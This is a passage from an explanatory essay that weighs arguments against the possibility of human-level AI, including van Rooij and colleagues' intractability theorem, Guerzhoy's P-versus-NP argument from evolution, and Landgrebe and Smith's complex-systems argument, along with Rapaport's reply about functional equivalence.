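Children are a further problem for the theorem. A child sees what other people do in many situations and learns to behave like them far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is computation, and their theorem covers any learning method, which would include one with all of a child's inborn tendencies. If the theorem applied to human behaviour as children encounter it, children couldn't learn that behaviour either.

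They could answer that intractability is about growth. The theorem describes what happens as situations become more complex, whereas a child only faces situations of limited complexity. But a machine that matched people would only have to face the same situations. *A Note On Tractability and AI* calls this an immediate objection to using complexity theory here, since all real minds and computers are finite. A method that takes 2^(n/100) steps counts as intractable, but it needs only 1,024 steps when n is 1,000. When n is 10,000, it needs about 10³⁰. The theorem doesn't show which of these cases human life resembles.

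It would be fairer to say that a child starts with the results of a very long search by evolution, and that engineers might have to repeat that search. Guerzhoy also has an argument about this, based on an open question in computer science: whether P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts think the answer is no. Guerzhoy argues that if they are right, if people are purely physical, and if producing beings who can speak is intractable, then something exponentially unlikely must have happened on Earth. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the experts about P and NP than to believe in such luck.

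This argument doesn't account for the possibility, suggested by his own SAT example, that a problem is intractable in general but manageable in a particular case. Evolution only had to produce speaking beings once, at one level of complexity, so it could have succeeded without extraordinary luck even if P ≠ NP. The existence of people still counts against the claim that no physical process could feasibly produce a human-level mind. But evolution took more than three billion years, so its success is weak evidence about what engineers can do in the next ten years.

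### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith's argument for impossibility starts from the brain. In outline, it runs:

1. To build a general intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model that reproduces what the human brain and nervous system do.
2. The nervous system is a complex system, which keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings and changes how its own parts interact.
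3. No mathematics can model such a system well enough.
4. So nobody can build a general intelligence.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that they have at most shown this to be impossible in practice with today's mathematics, and haven't shown that no better theory could exist. He adds that a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Meteorologists can't predict the weather in a particular town a month from now, but they can simulate weather that might well occur there. Turing made the same point about conversation in his reply about the continuous brain.

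Rapaport mainly objects to the assumption that engineers must model the nervous system at all. Two systems are *functionally equivalent* if they do the same job, even if they work in different ways. A pocket calculator adds correctly without modelling the brain of someone doing sums, and chess programs beat world champions without simulating them.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger for general intelligence than for chess, because nobody can write down everything a generally intelligent system should do. If people are our only complete example, engineers may have to learn from them, but they can learn from what people say and do without modelling the nervous system that produces it. Language models are already built this way. A trained network is a mathematical function, and it can hold a conversation on a subject nobody prepared it for, even though no one has a mathematical theory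 of conversation. Engineers can therefore build useful models of human behaviour without a mathematical theory of the brain, though this doesn't show that such models will ever do everything people can.
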